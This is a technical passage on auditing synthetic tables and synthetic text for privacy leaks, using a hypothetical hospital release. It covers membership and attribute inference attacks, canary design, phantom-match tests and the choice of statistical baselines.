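### Twenty correct accusations and one false one

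Suppose an attack on the hospital's table flags 20 of the 1,000 members in the test, and one of the 1,000 non-members, as members. If it does no better than chance on everyone else, its AUC, which averages over everyone in the test, is only about 0.51. Yet 20 of the 21 people it flags are members, a precision of 95 per cent, so a small group can face a serious privacy risk even when the AUC is close to chance.

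The 95 per cent figure can mislead in the other direction, because half of the people in the test are members. An insurer screening applicants from the whole region would meet far fewer. Precision depends on the share of members among the people the attacker considers:

precision = (share × true-positive rate) / [share × true-positive rate + (1 − share) × false-positive rate]

If one applicant in 100 is a member, then among 10,000 applicants the attack correctly flags two of the 100 members and wrongly flags about ten of the 9,900 others, a precision of about 17 per cent. The winning MIDST attack on a single synthetic table found 25 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. With the same proportion of members, its precision would be only 2.5 per cent.

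The right pool depends on the attacker. Somebody who already knows that a colleague was one of the hospital's 10,000 patients starts with even odds, since half of them were in the training data. But that person learns little from a successful attack, because they already know the sensitive fact that the colleague was a patient. The insurer does not know this, so its lower starting odds are more relevant to the harm. An accusation that raises the probability from 1 to 17 per cent is well short of identification, but it could still influence a decision about an applicant. The audit report should give both rates and the precision for each attacker in the scope statement.

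These figures are also very uncertain because they rest on a single false positive. With one false positive among 1,000 non-members, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.0025 to 0.56 per cent. If one applicant in 100 is a member and the true-positive rate is exactly 2 per cent, the precision could be between 3.5 and 89 per cent. Testing all 5,000 held-out patients would reduce this uncertainty. If five were false positives, the estimated rate would still be 0.1 per cent, but the range for precision would narrow to between 8 and 38 per cent.

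### Controls and repeated splits

A result near chance can mean that the release is safe or that the test is broken, and controls help show which. For a negative control, the auditor randomly shuffles the "member" and "non-member" labels and reruns the test, which should then perform no better than chance. For a positive control, the auditor attacks a release known to leak, such as a copy of the training data, and the test should succeed.

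Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026), in *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, used both. They work at Italy's national statistics institute and built a generator that penalises synthetic records for being implausible, repetitive or too close to a real record. They tested it on 10,000 artificial hospital records, using 9,000 for training. From the 10,000, they took 993 members and 993 non-members with distinct combinations of values. They used 397 of each to train the attacks, 297 to choose the attack and its threshold, and 299 for the final test. The copied release gave an AUC of 1, as expected.

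On the real release, one distance attack averaged an AUC of 0.49 over 20 splits but reached 0.548 in one of them. An auditor who ran only that split might have reported a weak but real leak. With 299 people on each side, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.024 in a typical split, so 0.548 is unusual for one attack but unsurprising among several. The attack that did best on the threshold-setting group averaged an AUC of 0.498 on the test group.

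Averaging over splits removes luck in how the auditor divides the test patients, but the result can still depend on chance differences between releases. Massoli and Spagnuolo therefore tested ten more releases and found an average AUC of 0.50. All ten came from one pool of candidate records and one set of fitted models, so the experiment does not show whether retraining the generator would change the result.

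Their positive control was also very easy to pass. Almost any distance attack can recognise a full copy of the training data, so this control would not reveal a test that misses subtler leaks. A graded series of controls would be more informative. The auditor could mix slightly altered training records into an otherwise harmless table, much as Ward and colleagues did in their simulation, and vary their share to find the smallest that the test reliably detects. The negative control should likewise repeat every step of the real audit. If the auditor runs 13 attacks and reports the best result, each run with shuffled labels should do the same, to show how high the best of 13 would score by chance.

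### How a test can miss a leak or invent one

False reassurance most likely comes from a weak attack. In a 2026 review of reconstruction attacks on tables, also titled *SoK*, standard distance attacks had AUCs from 0.50 to 1.00, depending on the generator. An AUC of 0.50 from such an attack means only that members do not lie unusually close to synthetic records. At the hospital, the auditor should add at least one attack designed for the type of generator in use, and use shadow models to test the patients most likely to stand out.

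Non-members who don't match the members produce the opposite error, an apparent leak where there is none. To check for this, the auditor can compare the two groups directly, and can also train a generator on a third group of patients and run the same attack on the synthetic table it produces. Neither test group influenced that table, so any success beyond chance must come from a difference between the groups.

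Preparing the test data can also reveal which records were in the training data. If the auditor's software uses the training data to scale columns or list categories, it passes on information that the attacker would not have. Synth-MIA avoids this by using only the synthetic or reference data to set the scaling and category lists.

The auditor needs a separate rule for people with identical rows. The hospital's table has only six columns, so a member and a non-member may well share every value, and no attack can then tell them apart. Massoli and Spagnuolo excluded such cases. This sharpens the test but limits the result to people with a distinctive row, so the auditor should report how many patients the rule excluded.

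An AUC well below 0.5 is also a warning, since an attacker can reverse the scores. This can happen when a filter removes synthetic rows that match real patients. Massoli and Spagnuolo's generator blocks exact matches with the training data, and their main release contained none, but nine of its records matched held-out people. Anyone who knows about the filter can conclude that those people were not in the training data. Members may also lie farther from the synthetic records than non-members, and an attack that labels only the closest people as members would then score below chance. To catch this, the auditor can run every distance attack in both directions and choose the direction using the same patients used to set the threshold.

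## Testing for attribute inference against the right baseline

The employer in the hospital's scope statement already knows an employee's age, sex, district and month of admission, and wants to learn the diagnosis. To test this attack, the auditor uses the synthetic table to predict diagnoses, first for members and then for people whose records the generator never used.

### Measuring the leak at the hospital

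The auditor first groups the diagnoses into five broad classes, the largest of which covers 70 per cent of patients. For each of the 5,000 members, the auditor finds the synthetic patients who match best on the four known columns, guesses the class that most of them share, and checks the guess against the real record. The auditor then does the same for the 5,000 held-out patients.

Suppose an employer uses the synthetic table to guess an attribute, and is right for 80 per cent of members and 78 per cent of held-out patients. Always guessing the most common class, without the table, would be right 70 per cent of the time. The table adds 8 points through general patterns, such as the link between age and heart disease, which work equally well for held-out patients. The other 2 points depend on the members' own records, so the leakage to report is 2 points above the non-member baseline of 78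 per cent.

With 5,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/5,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/5,000)

or 0.4 to 3.6 points. With 1,000 in each group it would run from −1.6 to 5.6, and the auditor could not tell the leak from chance. The formula allows for luck in who falls into each group but not for randomness in the generator, so the auditor also repeats the attack on fresh synthetic tables.

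As the EDPB's draft suggests, the hospital could also attack data generated with and without the record of each of the 100 patients it chose for shadow models.

### Rare groups and rare diagnoses

An average leak of 2 percentage points amounts to 100 extra correct guesses among 5,000 members. Those guesses could be spread across all members or concentrated among a few. In this invented breakdown, they all involve patients with rare combinations of age, sex and district.

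| Patients | Members guessed correctly | Non-members guessed correctly | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 with rare combinations | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| The other 4,750 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0 points |
| All 5,000 | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The interval for the rare group runs from 32 to 48 points even with only 250 people on each side, so chance cannot explain the gap. The attack guesses less accurately for members in this group than for other members, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would rank them as the safest. The auditor should define the groups before seeing results, because even if none of 20 groups has a leak, one will tend to show a "significant" difference by chance.

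Rare diagnoses need a separate count because overall accuracy can hide a leak. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 members have HIV, and an attack labels 40 members HIV-positive, 20 of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, the same as guessing that nobody has HIV, yet half of the people it labels positive do have the virus. If the same attack labels 22 non-members HIV-positive and only two of them correctly, the members' own records are revealing their diagnoses, even though overall accuracy for the two groups differs by less than half a percentage point.

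*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) scores attacks on rare values by ranking people by the attacker's confidence and checking how many of the top 100 have the value. An auditor can rank members and non-members separately and compare how many people at the top of each list have the value.

### Baselines that inflate or hide a leak

The same 80 per cent accuracy can produce very different headline figures.

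| What the auditor compares with the 80 per cent | Apparent leakage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A random guess among the five classes | 60 points |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 10 points |
| Held-out patients | 2 points |
| "Held-out" patients, half of whom were in the training data | 1 point |

The common nearest-neighbour test described by Steier and colleagues belongs in the first row. It averages the attacker's accuracy over all columns, with no comparison group, so a column in which 99 per cent of people share a value will look dangerous in any faithful synthetic table. Some versions give less weight to predictable columns. This makes the score less misleading, but it still does not show whether anyone's own record contributed to the score.

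Comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release has a similar flaw. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of the 2020 US census, argues that this comparison counts anything learned from the release as a privacy violation, even the fact that smoking causes cancer.

An audit can also miss a leak because the held-out patients are easier to predict than the members. If 74 per cent of held-out patients fall into the most common class, against 70 per cent of members, the baseline will be too high. The auditor can check for this by guessing that class for everyone and scoring the two groups separately. The scores should be nearly equal.

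### Reconstructing a hidden column

Nearest-neighbour attacks look for synthetic rows that resemble the target. The attack in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) instead exploits the accuracy of the synthetic table's statistics, so it can work even if the generator has not memorised anyone's row.

A table of four patients illustrates the principle, with one patient for each combination of district (North or South) and age (thirties or sixties). According to the synthetic data, everyone from South has diabetes, as do half the people from North and half of those in their sixties. Both patients from South must therefore have diabetes. One of them is in their sixties, so the patient from North in their sixties does not have it. The patient from North in their thirties must then have it, because half the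 people from North do. Together, the three percentages reveal all four diagnoses, even though each describes a group of two people.

Synthetic data reproduce such percentages only roughly, so the attacker looks for the set of values that fits them best. The attacker knows every column except the secret one, for everyone in the original table, and takes four steps:

1. List many groups defined by two known columns, such as married people who have a job.
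2. For each group j, find the share of matching synthetic records that have the secret value, and multiply it by the group's share of the original table. The result, rⱼ, estimates how much of the original table belongs to the group and has the secret value.
3. Assign each person an unknown number t between 0 and 1, and find the numbers that minimise the total error, Σ |rⱼ − qⱼ(t)|. Here qⱼ(t) is the sum of the numbers for everyone in group j, divided by the number of people in the table.
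4. Round the target's number to 0 or 1, which is the guess.

Before generating the synthetic data, the researchers replaced the target's secret value with the result of a coin toss. No pattern in the population can predict a coin toss, so the baseline for guessing without the synthetic data was 50 per cent, and any success above that must have come from the target's own record. The researchers ran the test 500 times on samples of 1,000 records, each time with a random target whose combination of values in the known columns was unique.

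The attack worked best against RAP, a generator that adjusts its output until selected counts match those in the real data. The secret attribute was a person's sex in the census data and a yes-or-no field about the type of unit in records of calls to the San Francisco fire department.

| Synthetic records released | Accuracy, census data | Accuracy, fire department data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
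| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

Extra synthetic records help reconstruction a great deal, because a larger release gives more exact percentages, although Guépin and colleagues found that extra records barely helped their membership attack. The hospital plans to release as many rows as it has training records, which matches the middle row of the table. If it later let customers draw unlimited data, a reassuring result for the single file would no longer apply.

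The attack did little better than guessing against CTGAN. But the average error in CTGAN's statistics never fell below 20 per cent, the limit the researchers had set for useful data. No generator without differential privacy met that limit while keeping the accuracy of every attack below 60 per cent.

Differential privacy helped even with a large epsilon. On the census data, a private version of RAP with an epsilon of 10 cut the accuracy of reconstruction from 87.4 to 49 per cent, which is no better than guessing. This supports Kulynych and Raisaro's view that differential privacy can limit attacks in practice even when epsilon is large, although another attack might do better.

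The main reservation about this attack is how much the attacker has to know. The hospital's employer does not have the age, sex, district and admission details of all 5,000 members. An attacker with that much information is more realistic when an organisation publishes the same people's data twice. Annamalai and colleagues give the example of a US income survey that exists both as ordinary records and as synthetic data combined with tax information. The hospital should run the attack if another body has published its patients' records without their diagnoses, and could otherwise use it to test the risk from its insider. The method only handles yes-or-no secrets, so the auditor would have to run it once for each class of diagnosis, and errors would add up across runs.

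### Anonymeter's three tests

The open-source tool Anonymeter includes a comparison with held-out people. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues designed it around the three risks in the 2014 European opinion (*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, 2022). A newer evaluation framework, *FEST* (2025), uses its attacks.

The singling-out test looks for descriptions that fit exactly one person. It picks a random synthetic record, combines several of its values into a description such as "a man of 65 or older from this postcode with four heart attacks", and keeps the description if it fits only one synthetic record. The test succeeds if the description also fits exactly one real record. A simpler version uses a single value, either one that occurs only once or the highest or lowest in its column.

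In a linkability attack, the attacker holds two outside datasets about the same people, with different columns. One might contain sex and postcode, the other age and number of heart attacks. The attacker finds the synthetic record closest to a person's entry in the first dataset, then the one closest to an entry in the second. If both are the same synthetic record, the attacker concludes that the entries belong to one person. Testing for this attack is closer to the EDPB's No Linkage criterion than a membership test is.

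The inference test finds the synthetic record closest to the target on the known columns and uses that record's secret value as its guess. A numeric guess counts as correct if it falls within a chosen margin of the true value.

Anonymeter runs each attack against training records and against held-out control records, and also makes random guesses to check that the attack is strong enough to be informative. It then calculates

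R = (success on training records − success on control records) / (1 − success on control records)

For the hospital, R is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09, so the attack achieves about 9 per cent of the improvement that a perfect attacker could make over the baseline. Readers could easily mistake this for the percentage of patients exposed, so the audit report should print the two success rates beside R.

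To check the tool, Giomi and colleagues mixed known shares of real training records into otherwise harmless tables. Once the attacker knew between 10 and 20 columns, the reported risk generally matched the share of copied records, except for linkability. On Adults, a census dataset with few columns, the measured linkability risk stayed at or below 20 per cent even when most of the table's records were copies. A low linkability score may therefore reflect the dataset's columns more than its safety.

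They then tested data from CTGAN. On Adults, the average risk was 0.055 for singling out, 0.016 for inference and 0.001 for linkability. These averages could hide a serious leak in one column or a small group, because they combine different attack settings and the researchers did not aim the attacks at vulnerable people. Anonymeter can report risks for each column and attack chosen subgroups, and the hospital should use both options.

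Two of its settings also need attention. The researchers made 2,000 guesses per attack, which would give the hospital's 2-point leak a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The hospital can narrow that margin by using all 5,000 patients in each group. The check on the attack's strength is lenient because it compares the attack with random guessing, which is right only 20 per cent of the time with five classes. An attack with 30 per cent accuracy would pass, although always guessing the most common class would be right 70 per cent of the time. Adding that constant guess as a second check would show when a low R reflects a weak attack.

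### Whether a statistical inference breaches privacy

The non-member baseline removes the 8 points that the employer gains about both members and non-members. Researchers disagree about whether such a gain breaches anyone's privacy.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and their co-signatories argue that predicting a person's attributes from population patterns does not violate their privacy. They were responding to a study that used names and places to predict people's ethnicity and questioned the privacy protection of US census data. In their view, the study confused applying a general finding to a person, such as applying the fact that smoking causes cancer to a smoker, with learning the medical details of a patient in the dataset. The predicted ethnicity changes if the person moves to another neighbourhood, so the prediction reflects how names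 and places relate to ethnicity rather than anything specific to that person.

Jayaraman and Evans provide evidence that attacks often exploit only such relationships. They studied predictive models, not synthetic tables, and compared published attacks with imputation, which means filling in a missing value from what is known about other people. When the attribute to be inferred was race in a census dataset, always guessing the most common value was right 78 per cent of the time, while two of the attacks were right 6 per cent of the time. Imputation without any access to the model did about as well as the best attack.

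The researchers also designed a stronger attack that reads the model's internal parameters. It identified some Hispanic hospital patients whom imputation missed, but it worked about as well on people outside the training data. When the researchers removed the roughly 39 most exposed patients and retrained the model, about 23 of them remained exposed, so withholding their records would not have protected those patients.

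Jayaraman and Evans point out that such inferences can still do harm, whatever their source. Releasing the model adds no risk if the underlying pattern is already public, but often it is not. An attacker with 5,000 similar patient records could use imputation to list 100 people, 62 of whom were Hispanic. With only 50 records, imputation found 24, fewer than the 28 expected from random choice, while an attack that also used the model's parameters found 50. Training the model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 made little difference, because the added noise leaves patterns shared by many people intact.

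The smoking example supports the view of Bun and his colleagues. An insurer who reads that smoking causes cancer may charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part in the research. If this counted as a privacy breach by the researchers, so would almost any useful medical study, and removing the smoker's record would not prevent the higher charge.

Their argument is less convincing when a release reveals something new about a small group. Suppose the hospital's training data include 50 men in their forties from one district, 40 of them with alcohol dependence, and the synthetic table reproduces this pattern. Removing any one man changes the proportion by less than two points, so a test based on individual records finds almost nothing. A local employer might still stop hiring men from that district. Most of these men have never been patients, and the inference may be wrong about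 them because the table describes people who needed hospital treatment. An accuracy test cannot detect this harm, because the men can be refused work whether or not the inference about them is correct.

The baseline can also have a different weakness when people in the data are related. Say two identical twins have a rare inherited disease, and one is in the training data while the other is held out. If the synthetic table reveals both diagnoses, the attack works equally well on a member and a non-member, so the measured leakage is zero even though the information came from one twin's record and not from a general medical finding. If both twins are in the training data, removing just one may leave the inference intact. This is another reason to keep relatives in the same half of the split. For a test with and without someone's data, the auditor should remove the whole family.

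The non-member baseline is therefore the right way to measure what people risk by having their records in the data, provided that the comparison group is independent of them. It does not measure harm to non-members, which Pilgram and colleagues leave to a "broader ethical framework". An auditor can supply some of the evidence for that discussion by measuring how much the release improves guesses about outsiders, compared with those of an attacker who has only public information. The hospital's table adds one percentage point for outsiders if public health statistics already let the employer guess correctly 77 per cent of the time, but eight points if the employer could otherwise only guess the most common class. If the gain is large for a small district, the hospital can merge that district with its neighbours or limit who sees the table, since deleting individual patients would not remove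 the pattern.

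## Testing synthetic text

The hospital's scope statement leaves out synthetic versions of its discharge summaries, which need their own audit. An auditor can compare synthetic and real table rows column by column, but summaries have no columns and can word the same fact in many ways. Suppose a real summary says that a patient "fell from a trapeze during a matinee" and a synthetic one describes "an injury at an afternoon circus performance". A search for copied phrases would miss the match, but the patient's colleagues could recognise the patient from either version.

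Exact matches can also be coincidences, like the phantom disclosures of telephone numbers in the first section. Or a language model may output a patient's name because the name appeared in web text the model was trained on before the hospital fine-tuned it. Auditors of synthetic text therefore need a held-out control group as well as tests that can detect reworded facts.

### Traces in pairs of words

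*The Canary's Echo*, which Meeus and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, describes how to infer membership from synthetic text alone. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and separately on 120,000 news articles. For each dataset, they prepared 1,000 canaries, planted about half of them 12 times each in the training data, and generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. The attacker had to identify the planted canaries from those synthetic texts.

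The most successful attack used a 2-gram model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before it. The attacker counts the word pairs in the synthetic text and calculates

P(b after a) = (count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V)

Here V is the number of different words in the synthetic text, and the added 1 gives pairs that never occur a probability above zero. Suppose the hospital's synthetic summaries use 10,000 different words and contain "takes" 200 times. If "takes warfarin" occurs nine times, the estimate is 10/10,200. Without one patient's summary in the training data, the pair might occur only eight times, and the estimate would be 9/10,200. The attacker multiplies the estimates for all the pairs in a target text, so many small differences can combine into a detectable one.

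Common phrases score well whether or not the target was in the training data. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues trained four reference models, two with each canary and two without it, and divided the target's score by its average score on text from the four models. They trained these models on the private dataset, so this attacker knew more than even the hospital's insider would.

### Canaries that leave traces in the output

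Auditors who have access to a model usually plant canaries made of very improbable text in its training data, because the model can predict such text only by memorising it. These canaries work less well when the attacker sees only synthetic text, because a model that has memorised near-nonsense is still unlikely to produce it when asked for a film review. The table gives the AUC for both kinds of access, using the 2-gram attack on the synthetic text.

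| Canary | Film reviews, model | Film reviews, synthetic text | News, model | News, synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the same source | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Improbable text | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The study's introduction quotes slightly lower figures for synthetic text, 0.71 and 0.66. As the researchers made the canaries even less probable, the attack on the model kept improving while the attack on the synthetic text fell towards 0.5. An auditor who planted random strings in the hospital's summaries might therefore find no leak in the synthetic text, even if the model had memorised every string.

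Meeus and colleagues' solution is a canary that begins like ordinary text and ends improbably. The opening makes the model more likely to write something similar, and the ending is distinctive enough for the model to memorise. They planted each 50-word canary 16 times and held the overall improbability constant. On film reviews, canaries with a 30-word ordinary opening gave an AUC of 0.760, against 0.673 for those with no ordinary opening and 0.741 for entirely ordinary ones. On news, the best AUC was 0.716, with a 20-word opening.

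The advantage disappears at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the attack found 6.9 per cent of these mixed canaries on each dataset, compared with 10.1 per cent of the entirely ordinary film-review canaries and 8.9 per cent of the news canaries with no ordinary opening. An auditor who wants confident identifications should plant several kinds of canary.

Very little of the leak consists of copied passages. Each film-review canary contained 49 word pairs (2-grams). On average, 29.6 of them appeared in synthetic text from models trained on the canary, and 28.0 in text from models trained without it. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either. The 2-gram attack worked better with more synthetic text, so the auditor should test as much text as the hospital plans to release.

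If the signal is so thinly spread, a language model may detect it better than a table of word pairs. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries planted ten times each, and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to 3,000 similar ones they had left out. This attack was far stronger than the 2-gram attack for every type of canary. The second model could sometimes complete a planted canary from its opening, although it had learned about the canaries only through the synthetic emails.

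Their canaries also need no private text. The researchers asked a language model for plausible company emails and raised its temperature, which makes its word choices more random. Auditors can read and repeat these canaries freely, whereas Meeus and colleagues' design borrows its openings from real records. The published pseudocode also feeds the canaries into the second model's training, apparently by mistake, since the text describes training on synthetic emails alone. Auditors who followed the pseudocode would expose the second model to the canaries directly, and could then detect a leak even if the synthetic emails revealed nothing about them.

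### Counting matches that happen by chance

Canaries show how a generator treats planted text, and the auditor still has to find out whether it disclosed anything about real people. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin and colleagues test the real records directly:

1. Toss a coin for each record to assign it to the training data or the held-out data.
2. Generate the synthetic text from the training data only.
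3. List the features that are rare in the two halves combined. These may be identifiers, or sequences of 11 to 20 words, that occur in only one record. They may also be the overall meaning of records that are unlike any others.
4. Look for these features in the synthetic text, and count the matches with each half.

The zero-learning hypothesis is that the generator learned nothing from the training records. If it is true, the coin tosses alone determine which group each match falls in, and each group should have about half the matches. The auditor rejects the hypothesis if the training group has more matches than chance can plausibly explain.

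At the hospital, the auditor should toss one coin per patient and also define rarity by patient. If a telephone number appears in two summaries of the same patient, a rule that counts documents would treat the number as common and ignore it.

### The bound for the Finance dataset

The researchers' Finance dataset contains 55,940 artificial financial documents with invented names, account numbers and other identifiers. They fine-tuned a small version of Gemma 3 on half of the dataset, held out the other half, generated 100,000 new documents, and used a Google tool to recognise identifiers. The new documents contained 763 identifiers that each belonged to a single record in the dataset, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half.

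Amin and colleagues count only the 271 held-out matches as phantoms, or just over 35 per cent of the 763 matches. That understates the role of chance, because the two halves are about the same size and so around 271 of the 492 training matches are probably coincidences as well. Chance then accounts for about 542 matches, or 71 per cent, and roughly 221 identifiers appeared because the model trained on them, though nobody can tell which ones from the counts.

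To test the zero-learning hypothesis, the auditor calculates a lower limit, p, on the training half's share of the matches:

p = T/ℓ − √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σdᵢ²) / ℓ

Here ℓ is the total number of matches (763), T is the number from the training half (492), dᵢ is the number from record i, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm (0.05). The raw share, T/ℓ, is 64.5 per cent. If every match came from a different record, the margin to subtract would be 4.4 percentage points. Amin and colleagues report a lower limit of 59.0 per cent, which implies a margin of 5.5 points. The margin is larger because some records supplied several matches. The lower limit is still above 50 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the result.

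The same limit on correct guesses that underlies auditing in one run turns this share into a bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(0.590/0.410) = 0.36

The result would disprove a claimed epsilon of 0.3 but not a claim of 1. It understates the leak, which exposed some 221 identifiers, because coincidental matches pull the training share towards a half. The bound also depends on the test. For the same synthetic text, it rose to 0.65 when the researchers counted records with at least one matching identifier instead of counting identifiers, and to 3.24 when they used word sequences to pick out records.

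Phantoms can still harm people. For example, a synthetic loan file that pairs a real person's phone number with an invented debt may harm that person whether or not their data was used to train the model.

### Rewritten, fine-tuned and privately generated text

Amin and colleagues applied the method to three ways of producing text. For rewriting, they told Gemini 3 Flash to avoid copying exact sentences and to leave out personal identifiers. For fine-tuning, they trained the small Gemma model with and without differential privacy, at an epsilon of 10. Panorama contains online posts by invented people, and Panorama+ contains their profiles. The AUC comes from the better of two membership tests, one based on shared word sequences and the other on similarity of meaning.

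| Method and dataset | Identifiers from training half | Identifiers from held-out half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, job postings | 116 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Rewriting, Panorama | 37 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Rewriting, Finance | 17 | 14 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting, Panorama+ | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting, newspaper comments | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Rewriting, tweets | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning, Finance | 492 | 271 | 0.63 |
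| Fine-tuning, Panorama+ | 356 | 230 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning, Panorama | 39 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Private fine-tuning, Finance | 15 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Private fine-tuning, Panorama | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Private fine-tuning, Panorama+ | 0 | 0 | – |

The instruction to omit identifiers failed for the job postings, where 116 of 121 matches came from the training half. A rewritten profile in Panorama kept a childcare worker's name and occupation but changed the date of birth and the parents' names.

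Word sequences need more careful counting because one copied passage of 100 words contains 855 overlapping sequences of 11 to 20 words. For the rewritten newspaper comments, 1,358 of 1,368 matching sequences came from the training half, yet the test did not reject the hypothesis of zero learning. The matches were concentrated in so few records that the random split alone could have produced the imbalance.

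Fine-tuning without differential privacy leaked identifiers from all three datasets. With differential privacy, Amin and colleagues found no significant leakage, and the number of matching identifiers in Finance fell from 763 to 26. The fall is reassuring, but 26 matches are too few for a sensitive test. Even if each match came from a different record, at least 20 would have to belong to the training half before the auditor could reject chance as the explanation. If the private model had leaked in the same proportion as the non-private one, about 17 would have belonged to the training half, and the test would have missed the leak.

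On Panorama+, Amin and colleagues' version of the canary attack had a small but significant AUC of 0.56, with and without differential privacy. Their own tests found no matches in the private version, so they had nothing to measure there. The AUC does not contradict the privacy guarantee, because an epsilon of 10 permits far more leakage than an AUC of 0.56 indicates.

Sun and colleagues found much larger leaks from fine-tuning. They inserted real, unusual texts once each and scored them with 32 measures of wording and meaning. Without differential privacy, the best measure reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of four datasets and identified 34 to 61 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. Choosing the best measure afterwards overstates an attack's success, but a version that chose its measures without using the test results still reached 0.76 to 0.79. The 2-gram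 and similarity attacks from *The Canary's Echo* reached at most 0.63 to 0.71 on the same texts. Small training sets may explain part of the difference from Amin and colleagues' results, since Sun and colleagues' largest dataset had only 5,102 texts.

An outside attacker could do almost as well as an insider. Giving the attacker similar real texts raised the best AUC by 0.009 on average, and adding access to the generation process brought no further gain. In a direct comparison on European legal documents, unusual texts were much more exposed than ordinary ones. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the attack found 50 per cent of the unusual members and 12 per cent of members chosen at random.

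With differential privacy, Sun and colleagues' AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. They interpret this as leakage that persists at every epsilon they tried, from 0.5 to 4, but much of it could be chance. Each test involved about 50 releases with the target and 50 without, and the best of 32 unrelated measures could reach roughly 0.6 by chance. Scores for two generators that do no fine-tuning were in much the same range and hardly changed when the researchers added privacy noise, as would be expected if the scores were due to chance. The measures they used overlap, so chance would usually produce less than 0.6, and some real leakage may remain.

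### Costs and null results

| Method | Extra work | Canaries | What a null result may have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | None, but some real records must stay out of training | No | Leaks in features nobody searched for, or leaks with too few matches to test |
| Meeus and colleagues | Four reference models and synthetic text from each | Yes | Leaks that word pairs do not reveal, or that the canaries were too weak to trigger |
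| Mitchell and colleagues | One model trained on the synthetic text | Yes | Leaks from real texts that behave differently from the canaries |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 releases for each setting | No | Leaks from kinds of text outside the tested groups |

Amin and colleagues' method is a good first test because it takes about a fifth of the computing that the canary attack needs and identifies the matching text. It also works when the hospital uses a commercial model through an API and only the provider can inspect the model. It can't show what would happen to a text more unusual than any in the data, so the auditor should add canaries if the hospital plans to fine-tune. Repeating the generation process 100 times is practical only for small models. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, also used 100 synthetic datasets per setting, but scored unusual records only with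 an n-gram model.

Some generators are never trained on the private text. In private evolution, a language model writes candidate texts, and the method uses noisy votes based on the private records to choose which ones to keep. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) presents a procedure for auditing this method that measures privacy per user rather than per document. It leaves the design of a one-run version, which would need less compute, to later work.

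Mitchell and colleagues warn that null results from weak canaries can mislead. They trained a model with so little privacy noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless: μ, which measures how far one record can shift the output, was several hundred even on favourable assumptions. Yet attacks on the model itself measured a μ below 1.35 with every older type of canary. At 1.35, an attacker correctly identifies 75 per cent of members and misclassifies 25 per cent of non-members as members. Only the new canaries produced a higher measurement, so an auditor using the older ones would have had no evidence that the noise was inadequate.

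### Text without names

The search found no matching identifiers in the rewritten newspaper comments or tweets, so both would pass an inspection for names, telephone numbers and account numbers. Yet the AUCs of 0.93 and 0.86 mean that an attacker who has a person's original text can usually tell whether it was among those rewritten. For example, one comment argued that football's governing body would never strip titles from three Colombian clubs with links to cocaine traffickers, and the rewritten version made the same argument about the same clubs in different words. The canary attack scored only 0.51 on both datasets, but it looked for planted texts rather than real ones, so the gap is not purely a comparison of the two methods.

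Removing identifiers from the original text before generation has a similar weakness. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial identifier-removal tool from Microsoft Azure left 74 per cent of the information in a medical dataset unprotected. *RAT-Bench* (2026) therefore rates anonymisation tools by how often an attacker can re-identify a person from what remains, including indirect clues. A colleague could recognise the trapeze artist from the job, injury and month of admission, even if the tool had removed every name and date of birth.

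Better removal software cannot fully solve the problem with one-to-one rewriting, because each patient in the training data has their own synthetic summary, which disappears if the hospital leaves that patient out. The EDPB's comparison with and without one person's data is meant to detect this kind of difference. The auditor should match summaries by meaning as well as by identifiers, run the same search on held-out patients, and read the closest pairs to see which facts remain after rewriting.

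## Similarity scores and the gap between claims and measured leakage

Many vendors of synthetic tables support their privacy claims with similarity scores instead of attacks. These scores measure how close synthetic records are to real ones. They usually take seconds or minutes to compute, need no shadow models and give clients a number they can read. But they can miss leaks that involve no copying, as can a search for names in synthetic text.

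### Three scores and their pass marks

Ganev (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance*, identifies three scores as the most widely used.

| Score | What it measures | When a synthetic table passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share (IMS) | The share of synthetic rows that exactly match a training record | The share is no higher than for held-out records |
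| Distance to closest record (DCR) | The distance from each synthetic row to its nearest training record | The 5th percentile is no lower than for held-out records |
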